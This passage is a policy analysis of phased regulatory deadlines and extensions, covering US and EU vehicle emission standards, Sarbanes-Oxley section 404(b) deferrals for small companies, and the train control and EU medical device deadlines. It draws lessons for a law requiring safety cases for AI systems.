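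According to the eCFR, manufacturers that certified cars to Tier 2 before 2004 could earn credits toward the fleet average or follow an alternative phase-in schedule. In the same rule, the EPA required refiners to lower the sulphur in petrol in steps by 2006, with extra time for small refiners and for parts of the western United States. Sulphur damages catalytic converters, so without cleaner fuel, new cars that met the standards could soon have stopped meeting them. The EPA expected the vehicle standards to add less than $100 to the average price of a car and less than $200 to that of a light truck.

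Tier 3 relied mainly on a falling fleet average. For passenger cars, the combined limit on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides started at 0.086 grams per mile in 2017 and fell by 0.007 grams each year to 0.030 in 2025. Every company had to lower its average each year, but it could leave individual models unchanged.

Averaging across cars works because smog depends on total emissions, so a gram of nitrogen oxides saved on one car offsets a gram from another in the same city. This approach suits large AI systems poorly. A developer may have only a few at a time, so requiring 25 percent of them to comply means little, and a well-supported safety case for one system does not make up for a weak one for another. The interim standard, which set a minimum for cars not yet subject to the new rules, is more useful for a safety case law.

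### Buying before the step

A published date affects buyers as well as manufacturers. The Basel schedule led large banks to build up capital early, as regulators wanted, but an announced step in truck standards led some buyers to purchase trucks before the stricter rules took effect.

The EPA's 2007 standards for heavy diesel engines required very low soot emissions from all new engines at once, which in practice meant a filter costing thousands of dollars. A trucking company that needed a truck in 2007 could avoid that cost, and the risk of an unfamiliar technology, by buying in 2006. American dealers sold about 253,000 of the heaviest trucks in 2005, 284,000 in 2006 and 151,000 in 2007.

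The rule did not cause all of that fall, because freight demand was also weakening. Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins tried to separate the two effects in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (2018). Using monthly sales data and controlling for economic conditions, they found a jump in sales before the standards took effect and a slump of about the same size afterwards. This suggests that buyers bought trucks earlier rather than buying more overall. Early buying still delays the emissions cuts, because a truck bought in December 2006 could run under the old limits for decades.

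The effect can be much smaller. For the truck standards it adopted in 2023, the EPA projected that sales of the heaviest trucks would rise by at most about 2 percent in the eight months before the 2027 start, and fall by at most about 2 percent in the year after. The size of the rush to buy early probably depends on how much the step adds to the price, how far buyers trust the new equipment and whether they have money to spend, so smaller steps should reduce it.

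The nitrogen oxide limit for the same truck engines had a gentler schedule, applying to only half of new engines from 2007 to 2009 and to all of them from 2010. Most manufacturers used averaging instead and built all their engines to about 1.2 grams per horsepower-hour, roughly halfway between the old limit and the new one of 0.2. This complied with the rule, but few trucks carried the technology needed for the final limit until 2010. A rule meant to give firms practice with the final requirement should not let them average emissions across their engines during the phase-in.

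AI developers could do something similar by releasing a system shortly before a stricter safety case requirement takes effect for new releases. Unlike a truck, a released system can keep changing, so a law could require a new case whenever the developer makes a substantial update. It could also set a date by which systems already in use need one.

### California's zero-emission mandate

California's first electric car rule had a schedule much like Tier 2's, but far less of it took effect. In 1990 the state's Air Resources Board required zero-emission vehicles, which in practice meant battery cars, to make up 2 percent of the largest carmakers' California sales from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003.

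The board promised to review the rule every two years. In 1996, after carmakers argued that batteries were not ready, it dropped the 1998 and 2001 steps and kept only the 10 percent requirement for 2003. In return, manufacturers agreed to put a limited number of advanced battery cars on the road as demonstrations.

The remaining requirement stayed at 10 percent, but the board changed which cars counted toward it. In 1998 it allowed very clean petrol cars to earn partial credit. By 2001 these cars could fill six of the ten percentage points, and hybrids and similar cars another two, leaving two for cars with no emissions. Carmakers sued, and in 2002 a federal judge blocked the rule for the next two model years. In 2003 the board rewrote it to restart in 2005, with an option that let manufacturers together supply as few as 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008.

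The board had good reasons for much of this. Batteries of the 1990s were heavy, expensive and short-lived, and carmakers cannot control whether anyone buys their cars. Forcing the cars onto dealers would have taught the state little. The early deadline also pushed companies into battery research, and the partial credits brought some very clean petrol cars to market. Even so, electric and plug-in cars did not pass 10 percent of the state's new car sales until 2021, eighteen years after the original date.

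The federal limits of 1970 had been just as ambitious, but in 1975 carmakers could fit converters to cars people already wanted, and the interim limits made them do it. California's headline figure was still 10 percent in 2001, as it had been in 1990, but the state had removed the early steps without setting an interim requirement on the same scale. Carmakers therefore had no established production to build on in 2003.

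### Europe's on-road tests

European regulators had a poor way of checking whether diesel cars met emissions limits. Since 2014, new types of diesel car have had to emit no more than 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Until 2017, manufacturers demonstrated compliance in a laboratory, on a gentle and predictable driving cycle. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published on-road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars, which emitted on average about seven times the European limit. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed cars to detect tests and clean their exhaust properly only during them.

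The European Commission responded with a test in which inspectors fix portable instruments to a car and drive it on public roads. Because the new test was harder, the Commission phased it in with a conformity factor, the multiple of the laboratory limit that on-road emissions may reach. The first stage, in 2016, was only for collecting data. The later stages were as follows.

| New types of car from | All new cars from | Conformity factor | On-road emissions allowed (mg/km) |
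|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | January 2021 | 1.5, later cut to 1.43 | 120, later 114 |
| September 2023 | September 2024 | 1.1 | 88 |

The legal limit stayed at 80 throughout, but the regulator changed what evidence a carmaker had to produce and how much error it would accept in that evidence. The Commission defended the last two factors as allowances for the uncertainty of portable instruments, which was fair because early portable equipment was less accurate than a laboratory. That argument does not explain the factor of 2.1, which mostly gave carmakers time to fix cars they had designed to pass the old test.

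Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which had to meet air quality limits, challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled for them, holding that the factors had in effect changed the emissions limit, which only the European Parliament and the member states' governments could do. The court left the factors in place for a time to avoid disruption, and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the EU's highest court dismissed the case, holding that the rule did not directly concern the cities and so they had no right to bring it. It did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

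The General Court's reasoning matters for any schedule that phases in proof of compliance. A regulator that may decide how firms demonstrate compliance can loosen a rule without changing the rule itself, and an allowance for measurement error is an obvious way to do it. A law can reduce this danger by setting the allowances and their end dates in the statute. It can also separate the part that covers real uncertainty from the part that only gives firms more time. Europe's conformity factors did fall in steps, and today's on-road test is much closer to the limit than the 2017 test was.

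The next European standard, Euro 7, keeps the 80-milligram limit for diesel cars but adds limits on particles from brakes and requirements for battery durability. The 2024 regulation applies it to new types of car and van from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars and vans a year later. For heavy vehicles, the corresponding dates are in May 2028 and May 2029. European standards usually include this gap, which lets companies keep selling existing models until a known date.

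### Which US standards stand in late 2026

In February 2026 the EPA repealed the federal limits on greenhouse gas emissions from cars, vans and trucks and withdrew their legal basis, its 2009 finding that such emissions endanger the public. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (EPA 2026) gives the reasoning. Massachusetts, California and others challenged the withdrawal in March, and the case was still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones 2026).

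The repeal did not change the limits on smog and soot. Tier 3 remains in force at its final 2025 level. Tier 4 also remains law, and its first steps are due in model year 2027, when they are mandatory for vehicles of up to 6,000 pounds and optional for heavier ones. *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* (Jones, 2026) reported that the two-year delay the EPA proposed in May was still only a proposal in mid-October. Carmakers usually start selling a model year in the preceding autumn, so the agency is reconsidering the 2027 step at about the time the cars reach dealers.

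A company that invested in soot filters for 2027 would have higher costs than one that had waited, which is the kind of problem the appeals court worried about in 1973. The EPA says few companies had planned to use such filters, which makes the problem smaller but does not remove it. Several environmental groups raise legal and technical objections in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Comments on Proposed Revision of Tier 4 Criteria Pollutant Standards, Part 1* (2026).

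California has lost the waiver for its latest electric car rules, and its wider power over vehicle emissions is in dispute. In September 2026 a judge temporarily stopped the EPA from requiring congressional approval of the long-standing exemption that lets the state set its own standards (Beamer, 2026, *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*).

For heavy trucks, the nitrogen oxide limits adopted in 2023 still apply from model year 2027. Guillén and Anchondo (2026) noted in *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule* that a July 2026 proposal would keep those limits. But it would scale back and postpone requirements on warranties and on how long the equipment must last. It would also let manufacturers sell engines that miss the limit if they pay a penalty.

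*EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules* (Domonoske, 2026) reports that trucks must currently run at reduced power if their emission controls stop working, and that an EPA proposal would replace this with a warning to the driver. Truckers complain that the power cuts disrupt their work, and the EPA estimates that the whole package would save $4,130 to $6,152 per engine.

Most diesel trucks clean their exhaust with a fluid that the driver must refill. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), a filing by environmental groups, reports that nitrogen oxide emissions can rise as much as a hundredfold without the fluid. It estimates that if 2 percent of heavy trucks ran without it, total emissions between 2027 and 2055 would rise by up to 38 percent. The 2 percent is an assumption, and nobody knows how many drivers would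 ignore a warning light. But the calculation shows that a standard's effect may depend little on its numerical limit. The EPA's proposal would leave the 2027 limit unchanged but could still weaken the standard.

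## Sarbanes-Oxley 404(b): how a deferral for small companies became an exemption

Like the warranty rules for trucks, section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 exists to make other requirements work. It requires an outside auditor's opinion but does not change how a company must keep its books. Congress applied it to public companies of every size, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, postponed it six times for the smallest ones. None of these had yet had to comply when Congress exempted them in 2010.

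Section 404(b) is a discouraging precedent, and probably the closest one, for a safety case law that added independent review only in its later steps, because such a law would follow the same sequence.

### What managers and auditors must do

Internal controls over financial reporting are the routines a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. A company might require two signatures on large payments, or bar the employee who approves suppliers from also paying them. Accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies had convinced Congress that these routines needed more attention.

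Under section 404(a), managers must assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year and publish their conclusion in the annual report. Under section 404(b), the accounting firm that audits the company must attest to that assessment by giving its own signed opinion. Auditors already checked the accounts, but that is a narrower job. Suppose one clerk can both add a supplier to the system and pay it. If the clerk is honest, the year's accounts are correct and an ordinary audit may turn up nothing. An audit of controls should still report the gap, because a dishonest clerk could invent a supplier and pay it. Auditors call a gap a material weakness if it is serious enough that a significant error could slip into the accounts.

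The SEC treated a company as small if its public float was under $75 million. The float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, executives and other insiders. If a company has 20 million shares and its founders hold 8 million of them, then at $6 a share its float is $72 million and it counts as small, although the whole company is worth $120 million. At $6.30 a share, its float is $75.6 million and it no longer counts as small. The SEC used the share price on a single day, halfway through the company's financial year.

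In 2002 the SEC gave companies above the $75 million line, which it called accelerated filers, less time to file their annual and quarterly reports (SEC 2026). It then reused the line for audits of controls, though it had not chosen $75 million as the size at which those audits start to be worth their cost.

### Six postponements

Under the SEC's rules of June 2003, larger companies had to start complying for financial years ending on or after June 15, 2004, and smaller ones for years ending on or after April 15, 2005. The SEC gave the larger companies one extension of five months, and they have complied since November 2004. It postponed the date for the smaller companies repeatedly.

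| Decision | New start for small companies | Main reason the SEC gave |
|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | July 15, 2005 | Auditors needed time to apply a new auditing standard |
| March 2005 | July 15, 2006 | Guidance for small companies was on its way, and a new advisory committee needed time |
| September 2005 | July 15, 2007 | The guidance was still unfinished |
| December 2006 | December 15, 2008 | The auditing standard was about to change |
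| June 2008 | December 15, 2009 | Guidance for auditors of small companies and a new cost study were pending |
| October 2009 | June 15, 2010 | The cost study had come out too close to the end of the year |

Most of these reasons were sensible when the SEC gave them. Companies had to judge their controls against a recognised framework, and the usual one came from COSO, a committee of accounting and auditing associations. That framework suited large companies better than small ones. At the SEC's request, COSO began writing a version for small companies, which it planned to publish in the summer of 2005 but did not publish until July 2006.

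In March 2005 the SEC granted an extension and warned companies not to treat it as a reason to slow down (*Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure*). Six months later it gave them another year. By then, a small company that had taken the warning seriously had spent money on compliance that it could have kept.

By 2006 the larger companies had been through their first audits of controls, and many complained about the cost. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors, agreed to rewrite its standard. The SEC separated the two requirements for small companies, so that managers would have to report on controls from December 2007 and auditors would have to attest a year later. In the Federal Register notice that set these dates (2006), the SEC told companies it would consider moving the auditors' date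 again once it had seen the revised standard.

The new standard took effect in 2007 and let auditors focus on the areas of greatest risk and adapt their work to a company's size. The SEC still proposed another year's delay, partly so that its staff could study whether the new standard was cutting costs. It received 67 letters, split about evenly for and against, according to the SEC's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2008). Forty-nine came from students at one university in Wisconsin, most of whom opposed the delay. Some opponents pointed out that the costs had already been studied several times. The SEC replied that its own survey would gather data on companies' recent experience that the earlier studies lacked.

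The SEC published its study on October 2, 2009, ten weeks before the deadline, and within days announced a further deferral of six months. It explained that many small companies might not have prepared because they had been waiting for the study. In *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2009), the SEC stated that every step needed to apply section 404 was complete and that it did "not expect to further defer" the obligation.

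In November 2009 the House Financial Services Committee added a permanent exemption for small companies to its financial reform bill. The exemption became law on July 21, 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, five weeks after the final deadline had arrived. No small company had yet been required to include an auditor's opinion on its controls, because a company whose financial year ended on June 30 had until late September to file its annual report.

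### Why the relief lasted

The 2009 study shows how one delay can create the reason for the next. Companies put off preparing while the SEC gathered evidence, which was reasonable because the evidence might have led to an exemption. The SEC then postponed the requirement because companies had not prepared. The studies' findings did not affect this cycle, since companies had already waited for months by the time the 2009 study showed that costs had fallen.

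The SEC also asked for little in return for the extra time. Small companies had nothing to do under section 404 until the end of 2007. The SEC could have required them to document their main controls by one date and have an auditor test a few of them by another. Regulators of train control systems later tied extra time to this kind of progress. Carmakers in the 1970s used their extra years to fit converters to millions of cars, but small companies gained almost no experience of audits of their controls.

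Small companies did get used to the managers' report, which was postponed several times before it began in December 2007 and which they still publish every year. In 2010 Congress kept that requirement but exempted small companies from the auditor's attestation, which had never taken effect for them. A year of complying with both might have made the exemption harder to pass, although it would also have given small companies a year of audit bills to show Congress.

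Even the managers' report was weaker than Congress had intended. The SEC let small companies "furnish" it rather than "file" it, which protected them from one kind of investor lawsuit. The SEC worried that an auditor might contradict managers who had reported sound controls the year before, opening the earlier report to second-guessing. Investors wanted auditors involved because they might contradict managers. The protection was temporary, but the SEC renewed it whenever it moved the auditors' date, so companies also faced less legal risk for a careless self-assessment while the audits were delayed.

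All companies below the size threshold faced the same deadline, so thousands of them had a shared interest in delaying it. Groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, community bankers and the federal Small Business Administration wrote in favour of delay, and leading members of the Senate's small business committee took up the issue with the SEC. A few large investors, including California's public pension fund, opposed delay. Most investors had only small stakes in these companies, and larger companies, which were already paying for attestation, had no reason to push for extending it to others.

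The costs were also easy to see. In 2003 the SEC had estimated that section 404 would cost the average company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 mostly very large companies and put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million, including the auditor's fee. The two figures don't measure the same thing, but they still did the rule great damage. Its benefits were harder to see, because they were frauds that did not happen and errors that were corrected early.

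Finally, an extension took little work. To make the change of October 2009, the SEC mostly replaced "December 15, 2009" with "June 15, 2010" in its temporary rules. As in March 2005, it did not ask for public comment, arguing that companies needed certainty immediately. The SEC acknowledged that some managers would wrongly conclude that their controls worked, that some would assess them less carefully than if an auditor were also checking, and that weaknesses would go unnoticed for longer. But it did not have to show that these harms were smaller than the savings, or name anything that small companies would do by June that they had not done by December.

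### How the exemption grew

Congress exempted companies that are neither accelerated filers nor large accelerated filers under the SEC's definitions, rather than writing a $75 million threshold into the statute. The SEC can therefore exempt more companies from attestation without a vote in Congress by changing those definitions, which exist mainly to set filing deadlines.

| Year | Companies released from attestation | When the relief ends |
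|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Float under $75 million | When the company grows past the line |
| 2012 | Newly listed, with revenue under $1 billion (now $1.235 billion) | After five years, or earlier if the company becomes large |
| 2020 | Revenue under $100 million and float under $700 million | When the company passes either line |
| 2026 (proposed) | Float under $2 billion, or less than 60 months of public reporting | When the company passes both tests |

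The 2010 law also required the SEC to look for ways to cut compliance costs for companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million. In April 2011, SEC staff reported that audit fees had jumped when section 404 took effect, but that compliance costs had fallen significantly under the 2007 standard. They advised against exempting any more companies.

A year later, in the JOBS Act, Congress did so anyway for newly listed companies. This relief is better designed. It lasts five years at most, and a company loses it sooner if its revenue passes the cap, it issues more than $1 billion of debt in three years, or its float makes it a large accelerated filer. Each company has its own deadline, so companies have no common one to lobby against.

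The SEC made the 2020 change on its own. Two years earlier, it had let companies with floats up to $250 million disclose less, but had kept the attestation requirement for those above $75 million. In 2020 it exempted companies with little revenue from the requirement, arguing that the fixed costs of an audit of controls weigh most on them. For example, a biotechnology company with revenue of $90 million and a float of $600 million, eight times the original threshold, no longer needed an attestation. The SEC did not exempt every company allowed to disclose less, because it worried that their financial statements would become less reliable.

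### The 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require attestation only from companies that have had a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and have filed public reports for at least 60 months. The SEC estimates that 19.2 percent of reporting companies would remain covered. The comment period closed in July, and the SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October 2026.

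The agency's main argument is that the threshold for large accelerated filers has stayed at $700 million since 2005 while share prices have risen. In 2005 that threshold covered about 18 percent of companies and nearly 95 percent of the total public float. It now covers 35.4 percent of companies and 98.8 percent of the float. A $2 billion threshold would restore roughly the original coverage. The agency also hopes lower costs will persuade more companies to list, since the number filing annual reports on US forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024.

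The argument about share prices is reasonable for filing deadlines, the purpose of the $700 million threshold, but weaker for attestation, which has started at $75 million for most companies. Raising $700 million to $2 billion multiplies that threshold by a little under three, and the same adjustment would raise $75 million to about $214 million. The proposal instead raises the attestation threshold to $2 billion, nearly 27 times its current level, so share prices explain only a small part of the increase.

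George Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a comment letter that Congress had designed the relief for new companies to be temporary and to end under specified conditions, and that the proposal would make it "the permanent default". By his count, about 1,600 of the companies that now obtain an attestation, or 58 percent, would no longer need one, leaving roughly 1,200 that would.

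Some of those leaving would be very large. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, had revenue of about $38 billion in 2025, employs about 75,000 people and has a float of $144 billion. It already obtains an attestation but could stop under the proposal, because it separated from General Electric in 2024 and has filed reports in its own name for less than 60 months. Reddit and GE HealthCare, which have also filed for less than 60 months, could stop too. Georgiev suggests letting companies keep their present status during the change and setting a much shorter waiting period for large spin-offs.

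This part of Georgiev's objection is hard to answer. The 60 months make sense for a young company building its finance department, but not for a business that spent decades inside General Electric. The SEC could accept his suggestion without changing the rest of its plan. His broader complaint concerns companies with floats between $75 million and $2 billion that are neither tiny nor new. The SEC answers that they represent a small share of the market's value. Georgiev replies that securities law protects the investors in each company, whatever its share of the total. He also doubts that the SEC's power to define a filing category lets it exempt most public companies from a requirement that Congress wrote for them.

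### What attestation costs

Small companies had good reason to complain about costs in the first years. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that among companies that had already complied, those worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue. Those worth more than $1 billion paid a median of 13 cents.

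Such comparisons do not show what the rule itself added, since small companies always pay more for audits relative to their size. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev estimated the rule's effect by comparing companies just above and below the $75 million line. A company with a float of $74 million closely resembles one with a float of $76 million, but in 2004 only the second had to comply, so the rule is the most likely cause of any difference in their audit fees. Because managers could hold the float down to escape the rule, Iliev also predicted each company's status from its float in 2002, before the line determined who needed an audit of controls.

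He found that complying roughly doubled audit fees for companies near the line. Their reported earnings became more cautious, as the law's supporters had hoped, but their market value fell. Shareholders, who were supposed to benefit, apparently judged that the rule cost them more than it was worth. This is the best evidence that small companies were right to complain. However, companies below the line had neither a managers' report nor an attestation in 2004, so the estimate covers all of section 404 rather than the attestation alone. It also measures the expensive first year, under an auditing standard that the oversight board replaced in 2007.

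In the SEC's 2009 survey, the average yearly cost of section 404 for companies with an attestation fell from about $2.9 million before the 2007 reforms to about $2.3 million after them. Most of these companies were far larger than $75 million. When the SEC extended the exemption in 2020, it estimated that a company with low revenue would save about $210,000 a year, around half of it in audit fees. In 2025, the GAO reported that audit fees at companies that had recently lost their exemption rose by a median of about $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it.

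These increases are much smaller than those Iliev found, though the companies differ too much for a direct comparison. The burden is still heavier for smaller companies. A cost of $210,000 is about 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $100 million in annual sales and about 1 percent for one with $20 million.

### Companies that stayed under the line

Companies can change their behavior to stay below a regulatory threshold. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) that companies with a public float below $75 million invested less than the control groups, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings. Each of these keeps the float down, and together they are hard to explain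 by anything other than the threshold. Some small companies were apparently willing to forgo growth to avoid an audit of their controls.

Later research measured the size of the effect by looking for companies bunched just below a threshold. Suppose that about 100 companies would normally fall in each $5 million band of float. If researchers find 130 just below a threshold and 70 just above it, about 30 have probably kept their float down, and the growth they gave up indicates how much they would pay to escape the rule. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), by Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu, applied this method to several thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. It estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company about 4 percent of its market value.

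Attestation is only part of that large figure. It also measures what managers would give up to avoid the rules, which may include the embarrassment of an auditor's adverse opinion as well as the auditor's fee. Ewens and colleagues found that these costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies, which makes it less likely that cheaper compliance will bring many of them back, as the SEC hopes.

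Float is particularly easy to manage because it depends on the share price on one day and on how many shares insiders hold. The SEC's 2026 proposal would average the price over ten trading days and require two years above the threshold, which should reduce accidental crossings and make deliberate avoidance harder. The revenue thresholds in recent AI laws are somewhat harder to manipulate, since a company that holds down its revenue gives up income. But a developer with revenue just below $500 million would face the same temptation to stay there.

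### What goes unnoticed without an auditor

Undetected control weaknesses can't be counted, so research on the exemption's costs has to estimate them. In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated how many exempt companies had reported sound controls when theirs were weak, and the effects of leaving those weaknesses in place.

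Exempt companies saved an estimated $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but those with undisclosed weaknesses earned an estimated $719 million less than they would have if they had found and fixed the problems. Their shares were also overvalued by about $935 million in total until the market corrected. That last figure is mostly a transfer, since people who sold at the inflated price gained what the buyers lost, so it should not be added to the lost earnings.

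The comparison of $719 million in lost earnings with $388 million in savings counts only audit fees as savings. The SEC's figures from 2020 suggest that a company's other compliance costs, mainly staff time and consultants, come to nearly as much as the auditor's fee. If that held for these companies too, their total savings would have been around $740 million, about the same as the lost earnings. Companies with weak controls may also have been badly run in other ways that an auditor would not have fixed. The study makes a good case that the exemption had substantial costs, but it does not settle whether the exemption was a mistake.

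Corrections to published accounts offer more direct evidence. In 2013, the GAO reported that between 2005 and 2011 exempt companies generally restated their accounts more often than companies with an attestation. The exemption probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because small companies have fewer accountants and would probably make more errors anyway. The GAO recommended that the SEC consider making companies disclose whether they had obtained an attestation, so that investors could tell. The SEC added a check box for this to the annual report in 2020.

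### Whether the exemption was right

There is a good case for exempting the smallest companies. Much of the cost of auditing controls is the same whatever the company's size, so it takes a larger share of a small company's income. According to the SEC, companies not subject to the requirement made up 51.9 percent of companies filing reports in 2024 but only 1.2 percent of the total public float. Their accounts are still audited, their managers must still report on controls, and a company that wants to reassure investors can pay for an attestation. A company with three people in its finance department cannot separate duties as a bank can, and its shareholders probably know that without an auditor's opinion.

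The case against the exemption is that weak controls are most common among exempt companies and that managers are poor judges of their own routines. An auditor's visit is useful partly because managers prepare for it. On the evidence, an exemption for companies with a float below $75 million looks defensible, but one that extends to $2 billion looks much less so. A company with a float of $1.5 billion can usually afford $200,000 a year for the audit, and many outsiders own its shares.

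The exemption itself is easier to defend than the way it was decided. Between 2004 and 2007, regulators worked hard to make audits of controls cheaper, especially for small companies, and at least partly succeeded. But no small company ever had to have one of these cheaper audits, so when Congress voted in 2010 it had no data on what an attestation under the new standard would cost a company with a float of $40 million, or on what the auditor would find. The SEC could have collected this data by requiring attestations from a few hundred small companies in 2008, perhaps with public money for part of the fees, and deferring the requirement for the others until the results came in. If the costs had still been out of proportion, Congress could have granted the same exemption on better evidence. A law that gives AI developers extra time before independent review could collect similar evidence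 by having reviewers examine some safety cases during the delay.

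## Extensions with conditions attached: train control and medical devices

Small companies that ignored section 404(b) turned out to be right, because the SEC kept extending their deadline and asked for almost nothing in return. Many US railroads and European medical device makers were also about to miss a deadline. Legislators gave them more time too, but made some or all of it conditional on completing work by set dates. The railroads then finished by their extended deadline, while the device makers' final deadlines have not yet passed.

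### Why firms wait

A firm facing a deadline has to guess whether the government will extend it. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss if the firm is unprepared and the deadline holds, and q the chance of an extension. The expected loss from waiting is (1 − q) × L, so the firm should prepare if C is less than that.

Suppose preparing for the deadline costs a firm 10 (C), and waiting costs it 40 (L) if no extension comes. If the chance of an extension is 0.5, waiting costs 20 on average, so the firm prepares. At 0.75, waiting costs 10 on average, the same as preparing. Above 0.75, waiting is cheaper.

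This calculation assumes that a firm granted an extension never pays the 10. That is realistic only if the rule may never take effect, as happened with section 404(b). If the firm expects to pay eventually and delay saves it only 1, waiting makes sense only when q is above about 0.97. Repeated extensions are therefore worse than a single one, because each makes it more plausible that the firm will never have to pay.

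The chance of an extension, q, also depends on what other firms do. A regulator can shut down one unprepared firm in a hundred without much harm to the public, but if ninety are unprepared, it will probably grant extensions. Say that q is 0.2 when few firms are late and 0.9 when most are. A firm that expects the others to prepare will also prepare, because preparing costs 10 and waiting leads to an average loss of 32. If it expects them to wait, its average loss from waiting is only 4, so it waits. Either expectation can come true without collusion.

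Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the idea in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. The government can announce that it will not pay for flood protection, but once the houses are there, protecting them is worthwhile. People know this, so they build. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow fixed rules instead of choosing the best policy afresh each time. But a statutory deadline is already a fixed rule, and legislators can still move it when enforcing it would hurt the public.

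Limiting extensions to firms that have made progress weakens the incentive to delay. Suppose the early milestones account for 6 of the total compliance cost of 10, and a firm that misses them gets no extra time. A firm that has done nothing now expects to lose 40 unless the government waives the milestones as well, so it will do the early work if it puts the chance of a waiver below 0.85. That chance should also fall once most firms have reached the milestones, because the regulator can then punish the rest without stopping the industry. A firm that has reached them has only 4 of the cost left, so holding out for a second extension is worthwhile only if the chance of getting one is above 0.9.

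### Train control

Positive train control brakes a train automatically if it is about to hit another train, take a curve too fast or enter a stretch of track where crews are working. In October 2008, a month after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, Congress required the system on many main lines by December 31, 2015. The mandate covered 41 railroads: the seven largest freight companies, Amtrak, 28 commuter railroads and five other freight lines (AASHTO Journal, *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*).

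By 2015 there were reports that no railroad could meet the deadline, and many were considering halting service, according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing (2018). Enforcing the deadline would have hurt passengers and shippers as well as railroads. Congress extended it on October 29, 2015, about two months before it was due to take effect.

Every railroad got the first three years of the extension, to the end of 2018. The U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2018) required each railroad to file a revised plan within 90 days. The plan had to state how much equipment the railroad would install and how many employees it would train by the end of each year. The Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, could fine a railroad that missed the totals in its plan.

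Railroads could get up to two more years only if they met six criteria by the end of 2018. They had to have installed all the equipment, acquired the radio spectrum and trained their staff. Large railroads also had to be running the system, at least in trials, on more than half of their territory, while smaller ones generally had to have started trials on one section. Finally, every railroad had to submit a schedule for finishing by the end of 2020 and promise in writing to keep to it. The regulator had to approve any railroad that met the criteria, as the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background* explains, so officials could not bargain over the terms.

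The regulator also published reports on each railroad's status, so passengers and legislators could see which ones were behind. The railroads supplied the figures, but it would have been hard for a railroad to claim it was running trains under a system it had not installed.

| Date | Progress of the 41 railroads |
|---|---|
| Late 2015 | None expected to meet the original deadline |
| Autumn 2018 | Nine commuter railroads at risk of missing the criteria for more time |
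| December 31, 2018 | Four finished, 36 applied for more time, one had a temporary exception |
| December 29, 2020 | All finished, on 57,536 route miles |

The first two rows come from the U.S. Senate hearing, the figures for December 31, 2018 from Mass Transit's *All railroads make PTC statutory deadline*, and the final ones from the Federal Railroad Administration (2020). The best evidence that the criteria worked is that nine railroads were in danger of failing in autumn 2018, with about three months left, and none had failed by the end of December.

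This evidence is not conclusive, because railroads had been buying equipment for years by then, and a 2015 derailment in Philadelphia that killed eight people had kept up the pressure on them. Railroads also used nearly all the time they were given, and the system arrived five years late. In December 2017 an Amtrak train entered a curve in Washington State at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing three passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that positive train control, which was not yet working on that line, would have prevented the accident.

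### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers products from syringes to pacemakers. An independent certifier (a "notified body" in EU law) must examine the manufacturer's evidence for all but the simplest products before they can be sold. The regulation required stronger clinical evidence and closer supervision of certifiers, and certifiers had to obtain new approval. It took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, but manufacturers with certificates under the old rules could keep selling until 26 May 2024.

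By January 2023 it was clear that this was too little time. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the 36 approved certifiers had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. At that rate they would have issued about 7,000 by May 2024. Over 21,000 old certificates were due to expire by then, about 17,000 of them in the last five months. Manufacturers would have had to stop selling products that hospitals needed.

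Parliament and the member states passed an extension within ten weeks. Their *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) let manufacturers keep selling the riskiest devices, including most higher-risk implants, until the end of 2027, and other devices until the end of 2028. To qualify, manufacturers had until the original deadline of 26 May 2024 to set up a quality management system that met the new rules and apply to a certifier. They then had until 26 September 2024 to sign a contract with the certifier. Those without a contract had to take the product off the market, according to Medtech Insight's *EU Regulatory Round-Up, September 2024* (2024).

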